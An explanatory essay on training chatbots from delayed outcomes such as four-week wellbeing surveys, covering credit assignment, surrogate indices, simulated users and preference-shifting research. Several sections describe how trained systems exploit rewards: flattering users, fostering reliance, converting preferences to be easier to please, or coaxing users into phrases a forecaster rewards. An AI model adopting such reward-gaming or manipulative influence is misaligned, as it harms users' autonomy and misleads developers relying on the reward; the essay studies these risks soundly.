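Training can succeed even when each step is only slightly better than chance, because errors in different directions tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. Taking hundreds of steps is practical when rewards arrive in seconds, but if each reward takes a month, the developer can take very few steps and needs large batches to make each one accurate. A company with hundreds of millions of users could probably collect such batches if even a small fraction of them answered surveys.

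### One score for twenty conversations

The employee's outcome may depend on more than one conversation. For example, she might have 20 conversations with the chatbot, one each weekday for four weeks, and then rate how able she feels to make career decisions on her own. If similar users average 50 out of 100 and she answers 58, R − b is +8.

We can imagine knowing exactly where those 8 points came from, although in reality nobody would. In the third conversation the chatbot helped her work out what she wants from a job, which added 10 points. In the twelfth it encouraged her to leave such decisions to it, which took away 6. Encouragement from a friend added 4, and the other 18 conversations made no difference.

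The policy gradient uses only the total. If each of the 20 conversations contains 10 replies, training makes all 200 replies more probable, and it gives the harmful ones from the twelfth conversation the same weight as the helpful ones from the third. Dividing the 8 points equally, 0.4 per conversation, makes the update smaller but doesn't distinguish good conversations from bad ones.

With enough users, these mistakes cancel out. People who have something like the twelfth conversation will finish 6 points lower, on average, than similar people who don't, and training will eventually make such conversations rarer. The number of users needed depends on the size of each conversation's effect. If a month of 20 conversations shifts the outcome by 10 points, and each contributes equally, one conversation accounts for half a point. By the rule of thumb for trials, detecting a 10-point shift takes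 about 77 people per group. Detecting a half-point shift, which is 20 times smaller, takes 20² times as many, or about 31,000 per group.

The effect of a habit that runs through the whole month is much easier to detect, because it adds up. If a developer gave one group a chatbot with the habit and another group the same chatbot without it, about 150 people in total would be enough to detect the 10-point difference. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues worked this way, with each participant's chatbot keeping the same degree of warmth throughout.

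Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't hold a habit fixed for each user. If the model chooses afresh between two equally likely styles in every conversation, nearly all users will get between 6 and 14 conversations in each style over the month. Because users' mixes of styles will differ so little, finding the same effect takes about 3,000 users instead of 150. A four-week outcome is therefore better suited to choosing between whole versions of a chatbot than to deciding which individual replies to reinforce. A developer could test ten versions side by side, but after a month it would have learned only which one was best.

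A standard way to give each conversation its own credit is to train another model, called a critic, to predict the final outcome from everything that has happened so far. If the prediction rises from 50 to 57 after the employee's third conversation, that conversation gets +7. The credit is only as accurate as the predictions. In the PUPPET study, forecasts made from a transcript and a starting rating were often wrong by 15 or 20 points.

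The conversations also influence one another, so their effects can't simply be added up. What the chatbot writes on Monday affects what the user asks on Tuesday, and whether she comes back at all. An early conversation may have had a large effect that has mostly faded by the time she answers the survey.

The chatbot may change during the month. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026 and existing threads continued on GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). If a user's four weeks included the switch, two models contributed to the outcome. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI adjusted the writing style of one version of GPT-5.5 soon after releasing it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports. To assign any credit, a developer would have to record which version wrote each reply.

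### How long a hundred updates take

Suppose a developer updates its model, gives the new version to users, and waits 28 days for their outcomes before updating it again. A hundred updates would take 2,800 days, or about 7.7 years. The 500 updates in the small training run described above would take about 38 years.

More users would not shorten this, because every round still lasts 28 days. They would make each update more accurate, as in the example of the frank and flattering styles, and a very accurate update allows a somewhat larger step. But the policy gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current model. Once the model behaves differently, users may respond differently, and the developer needs new outcomes to find out how.

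A hundred rounds would take ten months with a three-day wait, which is in the range Barnes had in mind, and a century with a one-year wait.

Models stay in service for far less than 7.7 years. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. The 174 days between those dates are enough for six complete rounds. In November, OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.6 Sol's removal from ChatGPT for 23 December, and it expects to keep retiring models that are two generations old, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

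Some models last longer, though not long enough for anything near a hundred rounds. GPT-4o had time for 22 rounds between its release in May 2024 and its removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Models also tend to stay available longer in the API, the service through which other companies build on them. GPT-5 has time for 17 rounds between its release in August 2025 and its scheduled API shutdown on 11 December 2026 (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026).

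### Using old outcomes for new updates

A developer can collect four-week outcomes from 100,000 users and use them for many updates. It can also start a new group of users every day, so that new outcomes arrive daily after the first 28 days. A hundred daily updates would then take a little over four months, well within the life of GPT-5.5. The 7.7-year figure applies only if every update must use outcomes from the latest version of the model.

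Relaxing that condition means training the chatbot on outcomes from an earlier version of itself. After 50 updates, the chatbot may write things that the earlier version rarely wrote, and the data contain little evidence about how people react to them. The same problem arises when a developer uses outcomes from a retired model to train its successor.

Statisticians have a partial remedy called importance weighting. It gives more weight to users whose conversations the new model would have been likelier to produce, and less weight to the others. A user's weight is the probability of all her replies under the new model divided by their probability under the old one:

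weight = π_new(y₁) ÷ π_old(y₁) × π_new(y₂) ÷ π_old(y₂) × …

For the employee's month, 200 ratios have to be multiplied together, and the product can be extreme. If each reply were only 5% more probable under the new model, her weight would be 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The estimate could then depend mostly on what happened to a few users like her.

Usually some ratios are above 1 and others below it, so they partly cancel. If they vary independently and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, 100,000 old outcomes are worth roughly this many fresh ones:

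| Typical change in a reply's probability | One conversation of 10 replies | Four weeks, 200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98,000 | 61,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 14,000 |
| 20% | 67,000 | 34 |

Data from single conversations stay useful as the model changes, while data from whole months can become almost worthless. The 20% in the last row isn't extreme, because if each word in a 300-word reply becomes 1% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 20 times as probable.

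Developers can limit the damage by keeping the model close to the version that produced the data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the methods in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, makes several updates from each batch but removes the incentive to change the probability of an output beyond a set limit. This makes the updates more reliable but restricts how far the model can improve before it needs new data. A developer could instead weight each conversation separately and ignore its effects on later ones. This would make the weights much less extreme but leave out part of the long-run influence.

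The AISI study suggests another option, which is to train a reward model on one batch of four-week outcomes and use its predictions as the reward. The developer could then run thousands of updates in a few days without waiting for new outcomes. The predictions would be most reliable for replies similar to those in the batch. AISI's method stayed fairly close to the chatbot's normal behaviour, because choosing the best of 12 candidates can't make any reply more than 12 times as probable. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* does, but a strong penalty also prevents useful changes. If the penalty is weak, the chatbot may write replies unlike any in the original batch, and the developer would have to wait another four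 weeks to learn how they affect people.

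## Short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes

A developer that can't wait four weeks for each reward can look for an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Cancer researchers often do this, judging a drug by whether tumours shrink because survival takes years to observe. Online platforms do it constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, usually lasting three days to three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years.

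For a chatbot, the early measurement might be the unhappy employee's rating of her first conversation, and the late outcome might be her wellbeing a month later. Training on the rating makes sense only if raising the rating also raises her wellbeing.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for estimating a long-run effect from early measurements. The method needs two datasets. The first is older and contains both people's early measurements and their long-run outcomes. The second comes from a new experiment that assigns people to a treatment or control group and records the same early measurements, but the long-run outcomes are not yet known.

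The researcher uses the old data to learn which late outcome usually follows each combination of early measurements. Applying that pattern to each person in the new experiment gives a predicted late outcome, called the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = average Y among past people with S = s and X = x

estimated long-run effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the control group

S stands for the early measurements, X for background characteristics such as age, and Y for the late outcome. With one early measurement and a straight-line relationship, this comes to a multiplication:

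estimated long-run effect = past slope × effect on the early measurement

The method depends mainly on a condition called surrogacy. Once we know a person's early measurements and background, learning which treatment they received must tell us nothing more about their late outcome:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". A drug that shrinks tumours but also damages the heart violates this condition, because two patients with equally small tumours have different prospects if only one of them took the drug.

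Athey and colleagues also assume comparability, meaning that people with the same early measurements and background have the same late outcomes on average in both datasets. The method also requires a fair comparison between the treatment and control groups, which random assignment provides. Researchers can't check surrogacy or comparability with the two datasets alone, because nobody in the new experiment has a recorded late outcome.

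Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, with nine years of records. They set aside the late outcomes from the Riverside site and learned the relationship between early and late outcomes from three other sites. The Riverside programme actually raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares the average effect so far with the surrogate index, both in percentage points.

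| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The average effect over that period was nearly double the nine-year result, because the programme's benefits faded later. With only three months of data, the index was much too low.

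This test was favourable because the early measurements included employment, which is also part of the nine-year average, and because all the sites ran versions of one programme. The link between a rating of a conversation and the person's wellbeing a month later has to be estimated entirely from past data, because the rating isn't part of that wellbeing.

### Predicting wellbeing from first-session ratings

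In the four-week relationship trial, first-session engagement ratings were 11 points higher for the warm chatbots than for the cold ones. Suppose a developer knew only this difference from the trial, and that in its past data, users who rated their first session 10 points higher had wellbeing 1 point higher a month later, on a 100-point scale. The slope is then 0.1, so the surrogate index predicts a wellbeing gain of 0.1 × 11, or 1.1 points.

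The trial found no discernible benefit. Its estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (another assumption), that margin is 1 point, so the trial just about rules out the predicted gain. With a slope of 0.05, the predicted gain would have been 0.55 points, too small for the trial to rule out.

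Surrogacy would fail if the warm style affected wellbeing in a way the rating doesn't capture. Users of the warm models felt sadder when the conversations ended. If enjoyment raised wellbeing by 1.1 points and attachment lowered it by the same amount, the total effect would be zero.

Surrogacy can also fail when the style affects only the rating. Suppose cheerful people give higher ratings and also have higher wellbeing a month later, but enjoying a chatbot doesn't change anyone's wellbeing. The warm style adds 11 points to everybody's rating. A person who rates the warm chatbot at 70 would have rated the cold one at 59, so she is less cheerful than a person who rates the cold one at 70. Among users with the same rating, those with the warm chatbot will have wellbeing about 1.1 points lower, which cancels the predicted gain.

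*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) <!-- -->describes how hidden causes of this kind make surrogate-based estimates too high.

The paper also warns of a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases with hidden causes.

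Comparability would fail if, for example, people in the past data gave high ratings because the chatbot solved a problem for them, while people in the new experiment gave them because it was charming. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding another measurement, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error. A developer could likewise measure early attachment alongside the rating, but in the four-week trial most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, so a first-day measure might have missed it.

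The warm style also kept affecting people after the first session. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a service violates the usual surrogacy condition because it continues to affect people after the early measurements end.

The trial's published averages can't show which condition would have failed. A researcher can test surrogacy directly by recording the treatment, the early measurements and the late outcome for the same people, then checking whether the treatment still helps to predict the outcome after controlling for the early measurements. Athey and colleagues ran this check in Riverside and found large violations of surrogacy with three or fewer quarters of data. Kirk and colleagues recorded the treatment, early measurements and late outcome for their participants, so their data would allow a similar check.

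Training makes these errors larger. In the straight-line case, if the past slope is 0.1 and the true one is zero, the index is wrong by 0.1 points for every point the rating rises. A style that raises ratings by 11 points produces an error of 1.1, and training a chatbot until ratings rise by 40 points produces an error of 4. Athey and colleagues show that a failure of comparability does little damage when the treatment barely changes the early measurements, but training on the index favors whatever changes them most.

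### What platforms learn from longer experiments

The workshop experts were fairly unworried about short experiments and agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. They also report that the early version of the long-run metric, which they call an autosurrogate, is often hard to beat. For example, a platform can estimate how many people will visit daily in six months fairly well by counting how many visit daily this week.

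That is only moderately reassuring for chatbots. Platforms mostly want to predict later use or revenue from earlier use or revenue, whereas predicting wellbeing from ratings means predicting one measure from a different one. The closest equivalent to an autosurrogate would be a wellbeing questionnaire after the first week.

Several of the exceptions involve the quality of content, which is also close to what a chatbot developer would worry about. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, including one that demoted clickbait. After a month, the group's activity was higher by most metrics, but after two years it was lower. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the comparison group's. In both cases, a developer using the early figures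 as a reward would have trained in the wrong direction.

The past slope can also mislead if a platform learns it from ordinary users. Heavy users this week tend to be heavy users next year because they have more free time, whatever the platform does. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, estimates made this way were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. A surrogate index also tends to produce narrow confidence intervals that don't account for this kind of error, so with a million users, the mistaken prediction of 1.1 points would look extremely precise.

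The experts preferred to learn the slope from past experiments, by comparing each one's effect on the early measurement with its effect on the late outcome. This can mislead when the effects are small. If one group has more cheerful people by chance, it will score higher both early and late, so a slope appears even when the treatments do nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants randomly in half, then estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. A developer also needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and Sigerson and colleagues say many organisations have too few.

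*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose actions, which is closer to training than estimating a single effect. It compared a targeting policy learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue over 18 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the two policies led to similar results, but the comparison had low statistical power.

### Spotify's podcast recommendations

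The best evidence that a system can learn from slow outcomes comes from podcast recommendations. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes how Spotify's recommender learned from them. Spotify faced the same problems of noise and credit assignment as a chatbot developer, because one recommendation is a tiny part of a user's 60 days on the service.

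Spotify's usual system recommended the show that a user was most likely to start playing. Maystre and colleagues added a prediction of what happens afterwards. For each show, they collected users who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each one came back to it over the following 59 days. They then trained a model to predict that number from a user's tastes. The new score for a show the user had never played was:

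score = chance of starting the show × (1 + expected return days)

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of starting a celebrity interview show and would return to it on 2 later days, and a 10% chance of starting a history show and would return to it on 9 later days. The old system recommends the interview show. The new system multiplies the chance of starting by the total number of days, including the first, so the interview show scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the history show scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

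For shows that a user already knows, the system also needs a record of the relationship so far, which Maystre and colleagues call a content-relationship state. They update it daily:

new state = α × old state + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened that day, otherwise 0)

With α = 0.9, listening once raises the state from 0 to 0.1, and two weeks of daily listening raises it to 0.77. The system keeps several versions with different values of α to distinguish new habits from old ones. Because a user may return to a familiar show without any reminder, the score is how much the recommendation raises the chance of listening today, multiplied by the number of extra listening days that follow from listening today. As in the definition of influence, the outcome without the recommendation is subtracted from the outcome with it, but here a model predicts both terms.

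Spotify first tested the method on a single recommendation in a home-screen banner. The old and new systems chose different shows for 63% of users. Among those users, the new system led to 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days, although fewer people started it. The predictions of return days were almost perfectly calibrated.

A nine-week test changed a whole row of recommendations. In the eighth week, people with the new system spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts overall. This is much smaller than 81% because it covers all their podcast listening, not just one recommended show. The gain took many weeks to appear in full, so an early measurement would have underestimated it.

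The system learns from past discoveries, so it doesn't have to wait 60 days after every recommendation. This relies on a form of surrogacy because it assumes that a recommendation matters only through whether the user starts listening, which is plausible for a banner.

It is much less plausible for a conversation. Thousands of people discover the same podcast, so Spotify can count how often similar users return to it. A chatbot rarely writes the same long reply twice, and one reply can affect the user's beliefs, mood and plans. Spotify can also see its outcome in its own logs, whereas nobody can read a user's wellbeing from her chat logs. The method might work for a chatbot that chooses from a fixed set of exercises, such as a salary worksheet or a list of questions to ask a manager. A developer could then record which exercises the employee has tried and ask later users how useful each one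 was.

### Learning at two speeds

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) offers a more general way to use scarce slow feedback. The developer first uses plentiful fast feedback to train a family of policies that differ in an adjustable way, such as how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The developer then uses the slow feedback only to learn which policy suits which kind of user.

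Choosing a setting takes far less data than learning to write. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, fast feedback was enough to learn 49 of them, which cut the slow feedback needed by about 98%. This fits the earlier argument for using four-week outcomes to choose between whole versions of a chatbot.

Rastogi and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, tested the method in three settings. In the one closest to ordinary chatbot use, a language model played users such as a child or an expert for five turns, and another model then judged whether that user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. The method did better than policies that treated everyone the same. In the other two, a simulated restaurant-advice system and a video recommender, it produced slightly lower short-term engagement but much better long-term results.

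The researchers simulated the long-term reward in all three settings, and in the conversation experiment "long-term" meant five turns. They list the lack of public data with real feedback at several timescales as a limitation. The method also can't find a good chatbot outside the family it starts with. If every version in that family gained its ratings by flattering users to some degree, developers could use a month of wellbeing data only to pick the least harmful one.

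### Engagement and satisfaction as rewards

For companies that care directly about whether users keep coming back, engagement is close to the goal itself. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) is an early example from Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots. The company trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot generated several replies, and the reward model rejected those with low scores. In randomised tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

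This is evidence that a developer can deliberately influence how much people use a chatbot, even with GPT-J, a small model by later standards. As in the AISI persuasion study, Irvine and colleagues used the scores to select replies without changing the chatbot's weights. They left further training of the chatbot with the reward model to future work.

Longer conversations aren't necessarily better. In an experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, and people spent more effort rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. Chai's users did come back more, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't just wasting their time. But a lonely user who returns every evening raises retention whether the conversations help her or replace her friends, so training on retention would reinforce both kinds of conversation.

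Google has since tried adding users' own judgements to the reward in a large recommender system. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues) analysed over two million interactions with survey responses and found that people who finished the same share of an item could differ widely in how satisfied they were. Behaviour was therefore an incomplete guide to satisfaction. Only about 2% of people answered the surveys, and there was roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals.

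They therefore trained a model to predict the missing answers and combined the predictions with engagement in the reward. In live experiments, this increased satisfying experiences and reduced unsatisfying ones. The result shows that a company can train a recommender on sparse survey answers at scale, but it doesn't show that the method works for written replies. The predictions may be wrong for people who never answer surveys. If those who do answer are unusually fond of the service, training will shift the system towards their tastes for everyone.

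### Simulated users

A simulator can model a month of a user's behavior in a few seconds. It can replace people during training, as in the earlier persuasion experiments, and it can also help researchers design a reward for use with real people, as in a study of toothbrushing.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, were preparing a trial of an app that decides twice a day whether to send a reminder. A reminder might improve brushing today but annoy people enough that they ignore the next one. With only about 72 users planned, the researchers didn't expect enough data to learn this delayed effect, so they wrote it into the reward:

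reward = brushing quality − penalty

The penalty applies only when the app sends a reminder after many recent ones. For people who already brush well, it applies after fewer reminders, because the researchers thought they were more likely to find reminders annoying. To choose its size, the researchers built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 real people and tried different values across a range of plausible conditions. They judged each value by total brushing quality, not by the adjusted reward.

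Those 13 people had never received reminders, so their records couldn't show how reminders wear off, and the researchers had to assume how the simulated users would react. A chatbot developer could similarly penalise replies that encourage a user to hand over her decisions, but a simulator couldn't provide evidence that the penalty is the right size unless someone had already measured the effect of such replies on people.

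Training on simulated users amplifies whatever the simulator gets wrong about people, such as the unrealistic belief changes that Moore and colleagues found. If a simulated employee becomes more confident whenever a reply contains a numbered plan, the chatbot will learn to write numbered plans, even if real employees ignore them. Measuring whether real people's later outcomes improve is a more useful test than trying the chatbot on another simulated user, which may not reveal the problem because language models learn from similar text and can share quirks.

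### Ratings after simulated consequences

A person rating advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can make that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) tries to fix this by delaying the rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees those consequences before giving a score. A customer may at first rate a conversation highly if a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has a feature she needs, but not after a simulated purchase reveals that the feature is missing.

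Liang and colleagues used simulated feedback to train assistants this way for tasks such as shopping advice. Real participants then achieved their goals more often, and were more satisfied, with these assistants than with one trained on immediate ratings. Because the final test involved people, this is better evidence than a simulation alone.

The method suits shopping because the simulator can check a list of the product's features. It has no such list for the employee's next job, so it has to generate an outcome for her resignation, and training would amplify its errors about the world. If it usually predicts that people who leave bad jobs soon find better ones, the chatbot will learn to recommend resigning. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even when the model generates the consequences from its own representation of the world, because the reply then has less influence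 on what the rater expects. This addresses misleading replies, but it doesn't make the simulated consequences correct.

### Forecasts of belief change

A developer can also use a model's forecast of how far a conversation will change a user's beliefs. Such forecasts were unreliable for individuals in the PUPPET study, but the AISI team's reward model showed that a weak forecast can still help to choose between many replies.

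Choosing the highest score also selects for the forecaster's errors. Suppose the scores of 12 candidate replies correlate at 0.3 with their true effects, and both follow normal distributions. The top reply's score should be about 1.63 standard deviations above average, but its true effect should be only 0.3 × 1.63, or 0.49, standard deviations above average. The selection still helps, but by much less than you would expect from the scores. Even a correlation of 0.3 may not hold once training has moved the model away from the original data.

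Training a chatbot on a forecaster's predictions can cause some predictable errors. A forecaster that reads the whole transcript may learn that users who write "that makes sense" tend to change their answers. The chatbot could then learn to get users to write this, for example by asking whether they agree, without changing their beliefs any further. A forecaster trained on answers given straight after a conversation would also reward changes that fade within weeks as much as changes that last.

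A developer using forecasts of four-week outcomes could check them as the AISI team did, by testing a finished version of its chatbot on new people, with the previous version as the control. The test would take one month in total rather than one month per update, and would give the developer new data for correcting the forecaster.

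## Which influence to reward, and how models exploit the reward

A forecaster that correctly predicted every user's change of mind within seconds would remove the problems of delay and noise. The developer would still have to decide which changes to reward, because a chatbot can move a belief by 20 points by correcting a mistake or by introducing one. Training would also push the chatbot to raise its score by any means that worked, including ones the developer never intended.

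### Four rules for scoring a change

A pupil confidently writes that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, and a tutoring chatbot shows her that this is wrong. A man asks a chatbot to help him send £5,000 to a woman he has only met online, and the chatbot convinces him that she is a fraudster. The unhappy employee gets sensible advice from a chatbot every evening, and after two months she no longer makes any career decision alone. Most people would approve of the lesson and the warning, but feel uneasy about the employee's reliance.

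The table shows how four simple rules would score these conversations.

| Rule | Correcting the pupil | Stopping the scam | Fostering reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise all change | Low | Low | Low |
| Reward movement towards the truth | High | High | No clear score |
| Reward what the earlier self wanted | High if she wanted to learn, low if she wanted praise | Low, because he wanted to send the money | High if she wanted quick answers, low if she wanted to decide for herself |
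| Reward what the later self endorses | High | High | Probably high |

Penalising all change discourages reliance, but it also trains the tutor to leave mistakes uncorrected. The size of the penalty also depends on the baseline. The man has changed his mind completely since that morning, so the penalty is large if the baseline is his earlier view. It may be close to zero if the baseline is similar men who had no chatbot, compared with him six months later, because by then they will have lost £5,000 and discovered the fraud too.

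Rewarding movement towards the truth works well for the pupil and the scam, provided the developer knows the truth. It gives no clear score for reliance, because all the advice the employee received may have been accurate. The reward also doesn't depend on the method, so a tutor that frightens a pupil into the right answer scores as well as one that explains it.

What the man's earlier self wanted depends on which of his wishes we count. He wanted to send the money, but he presumably also wanted to keep his savings if the woman was lying. Counting the deeper wish, to keep his savings, gives the right answer, but then the developer is choosing among his wishes for him.

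The user has learned from the conversation by the time it ends, which is a good reason to ask for her judgment then. But the conversation may also have changed the standards she judges by. The employee may be sincerely grateful for an adviser she has come to depend on. A chatbot working for the fraudster would also score well if the developer asked the victim for his opinion before he discovered the fraud.

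### Preferences that the system can change

This difficulty with the later self is part of a more general problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training methods assume people's preferences are fixed. If a system can change the preferences that determine its reward, it can score better by making people easier to please.

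The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is what follows. The new element is θ, which covers everything about the person that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can get a different score depending on which version of the person judges it.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At the start, Bob would give each showing −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he would give each showing +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total for n showings is:

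| Who judges each showing | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 × n |
| Bob as he is when it happens | −100 + 100 × (n − 1) |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 × n |

A system that maximises Bob's moment-to-moment reward does best to convert him if it expects to show him at least three items. One that maximises his final judgement does best to convert him even if it shows him only one. Only the objective of satisfying his original preferences rules out converting him.

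Rewarding a system for satisfying a user's original preferences also causes problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him believing, and to convert him back if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Fulfilling someone's original wishes can also change what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

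Existing training methods roughly resemble these cases. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use the user's judgement at each moment. Human raters usually judge a chatbot's reply after reading it, so ordinary RLHF is closer to using the final judgement, which can reward flattery, convenient omissions and an authoritative tone.

The incentive to influence users also depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the system would earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, influencing them becomes the best policy over a long enough period. A reward measured over four weeks could therefore encourage some influence that a reward for a single reply would not. But a longer period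 can also capture harms that a shorter one misses, as when clickbait gets clicks today and loses the user's trust later. Neither a short nor a long period removes the incentive in every case.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One that it proposes allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This would block the employee's growing reliance if she originally wanted to make her own decisions. But it would also block the scam warning, which the man objected to before he changed his mind, and in Bob's case it permits the system only to do nothing.

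These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. Bob's scores could equally describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him started, an influence many people would approve of. People often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, without a theory of which version of the friend should decide. Carroll and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, and suggest that AI systems might also reach acceptable compromises.

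### A penalty for shifting preferences

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers tried to build such a compromise into training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences change. They used this model to simulate users interacting with a new recommender before anyone released it, and added two terms to its reward:

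reward = engagement now + a × engagement under initial preferences + b × engagement under "natural" preferences

The extra terms measure how much users would have enjoyed the same items if they had kept their initial preferences, and if their preferences had developed without the recommender's influence. The researchers approximated these uninfluenced preferences by simulating a recommender that showed items at random. A system that changes users' preferences and then satisfies the new ones does well on the first term but poorly on the other two.

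In simulations with all three terms weighted equally, the results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning were:

| Score | Without the extra terms | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement now | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might not accept. The gains in the other two rows show that the training worked as designed. They don't show that users would be better off, because the researchers trained the system to increase those two quantities.

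The simulation also included users whose exact preferences the researchers knew, and an environment in which changing those preferences increased the recommender's reward. The researchers' learned model of users gave the unpenalised recommender a total score of 8.91, compared with a true score of 6.33. The learned model therefore overrated this manipulative recommender, though it still ranked the penalised one higher.

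The researchers acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless or useful ones. They also don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences from changing. For a chatbot, the baseline is hard to define, since a chatbot that picked its replies at random would be useless. A developer could use people without a chatbot as the baseline instead, but what would have happened without one isn't always good. The man in the scam example, for instance, would have lost his money.

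### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Many political questions have no agreed true answer that a chatbot could be rewarded for moving users towards. One alternative is to find a fair process for changing people's minds and check whether the chatbot changes them in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again.

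The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform and rules for chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Unlike in most persuasion trials, the researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone.

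Conversations about the policies averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the AI questions (p = 0.01) and for the other political questions (p = 0.02).

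The travel group showed no significant association, which Hewitt and colleagues take as evidence that the discussion itself caused the pattern. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so its estimates were noisier and less likely to reach significance. Directly testing the difference between the groups would provide stronger evidence.

The polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have agreed with users more than political opponents would, though they didn't test this.

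Agreement with the polls makes it less likely that the models were pushing opinion in an arbitrary or partisan direction, but it doesn't show how they changed people's minds. If a poll increased support for a climate target because people learned about its costs and benefits, a chatbot could match that result by frightening them. The average change can also match even if individuals changed their minds differently. And if a chatbot knew something the poll's participants didn't, moving people the other way might be an improvement.

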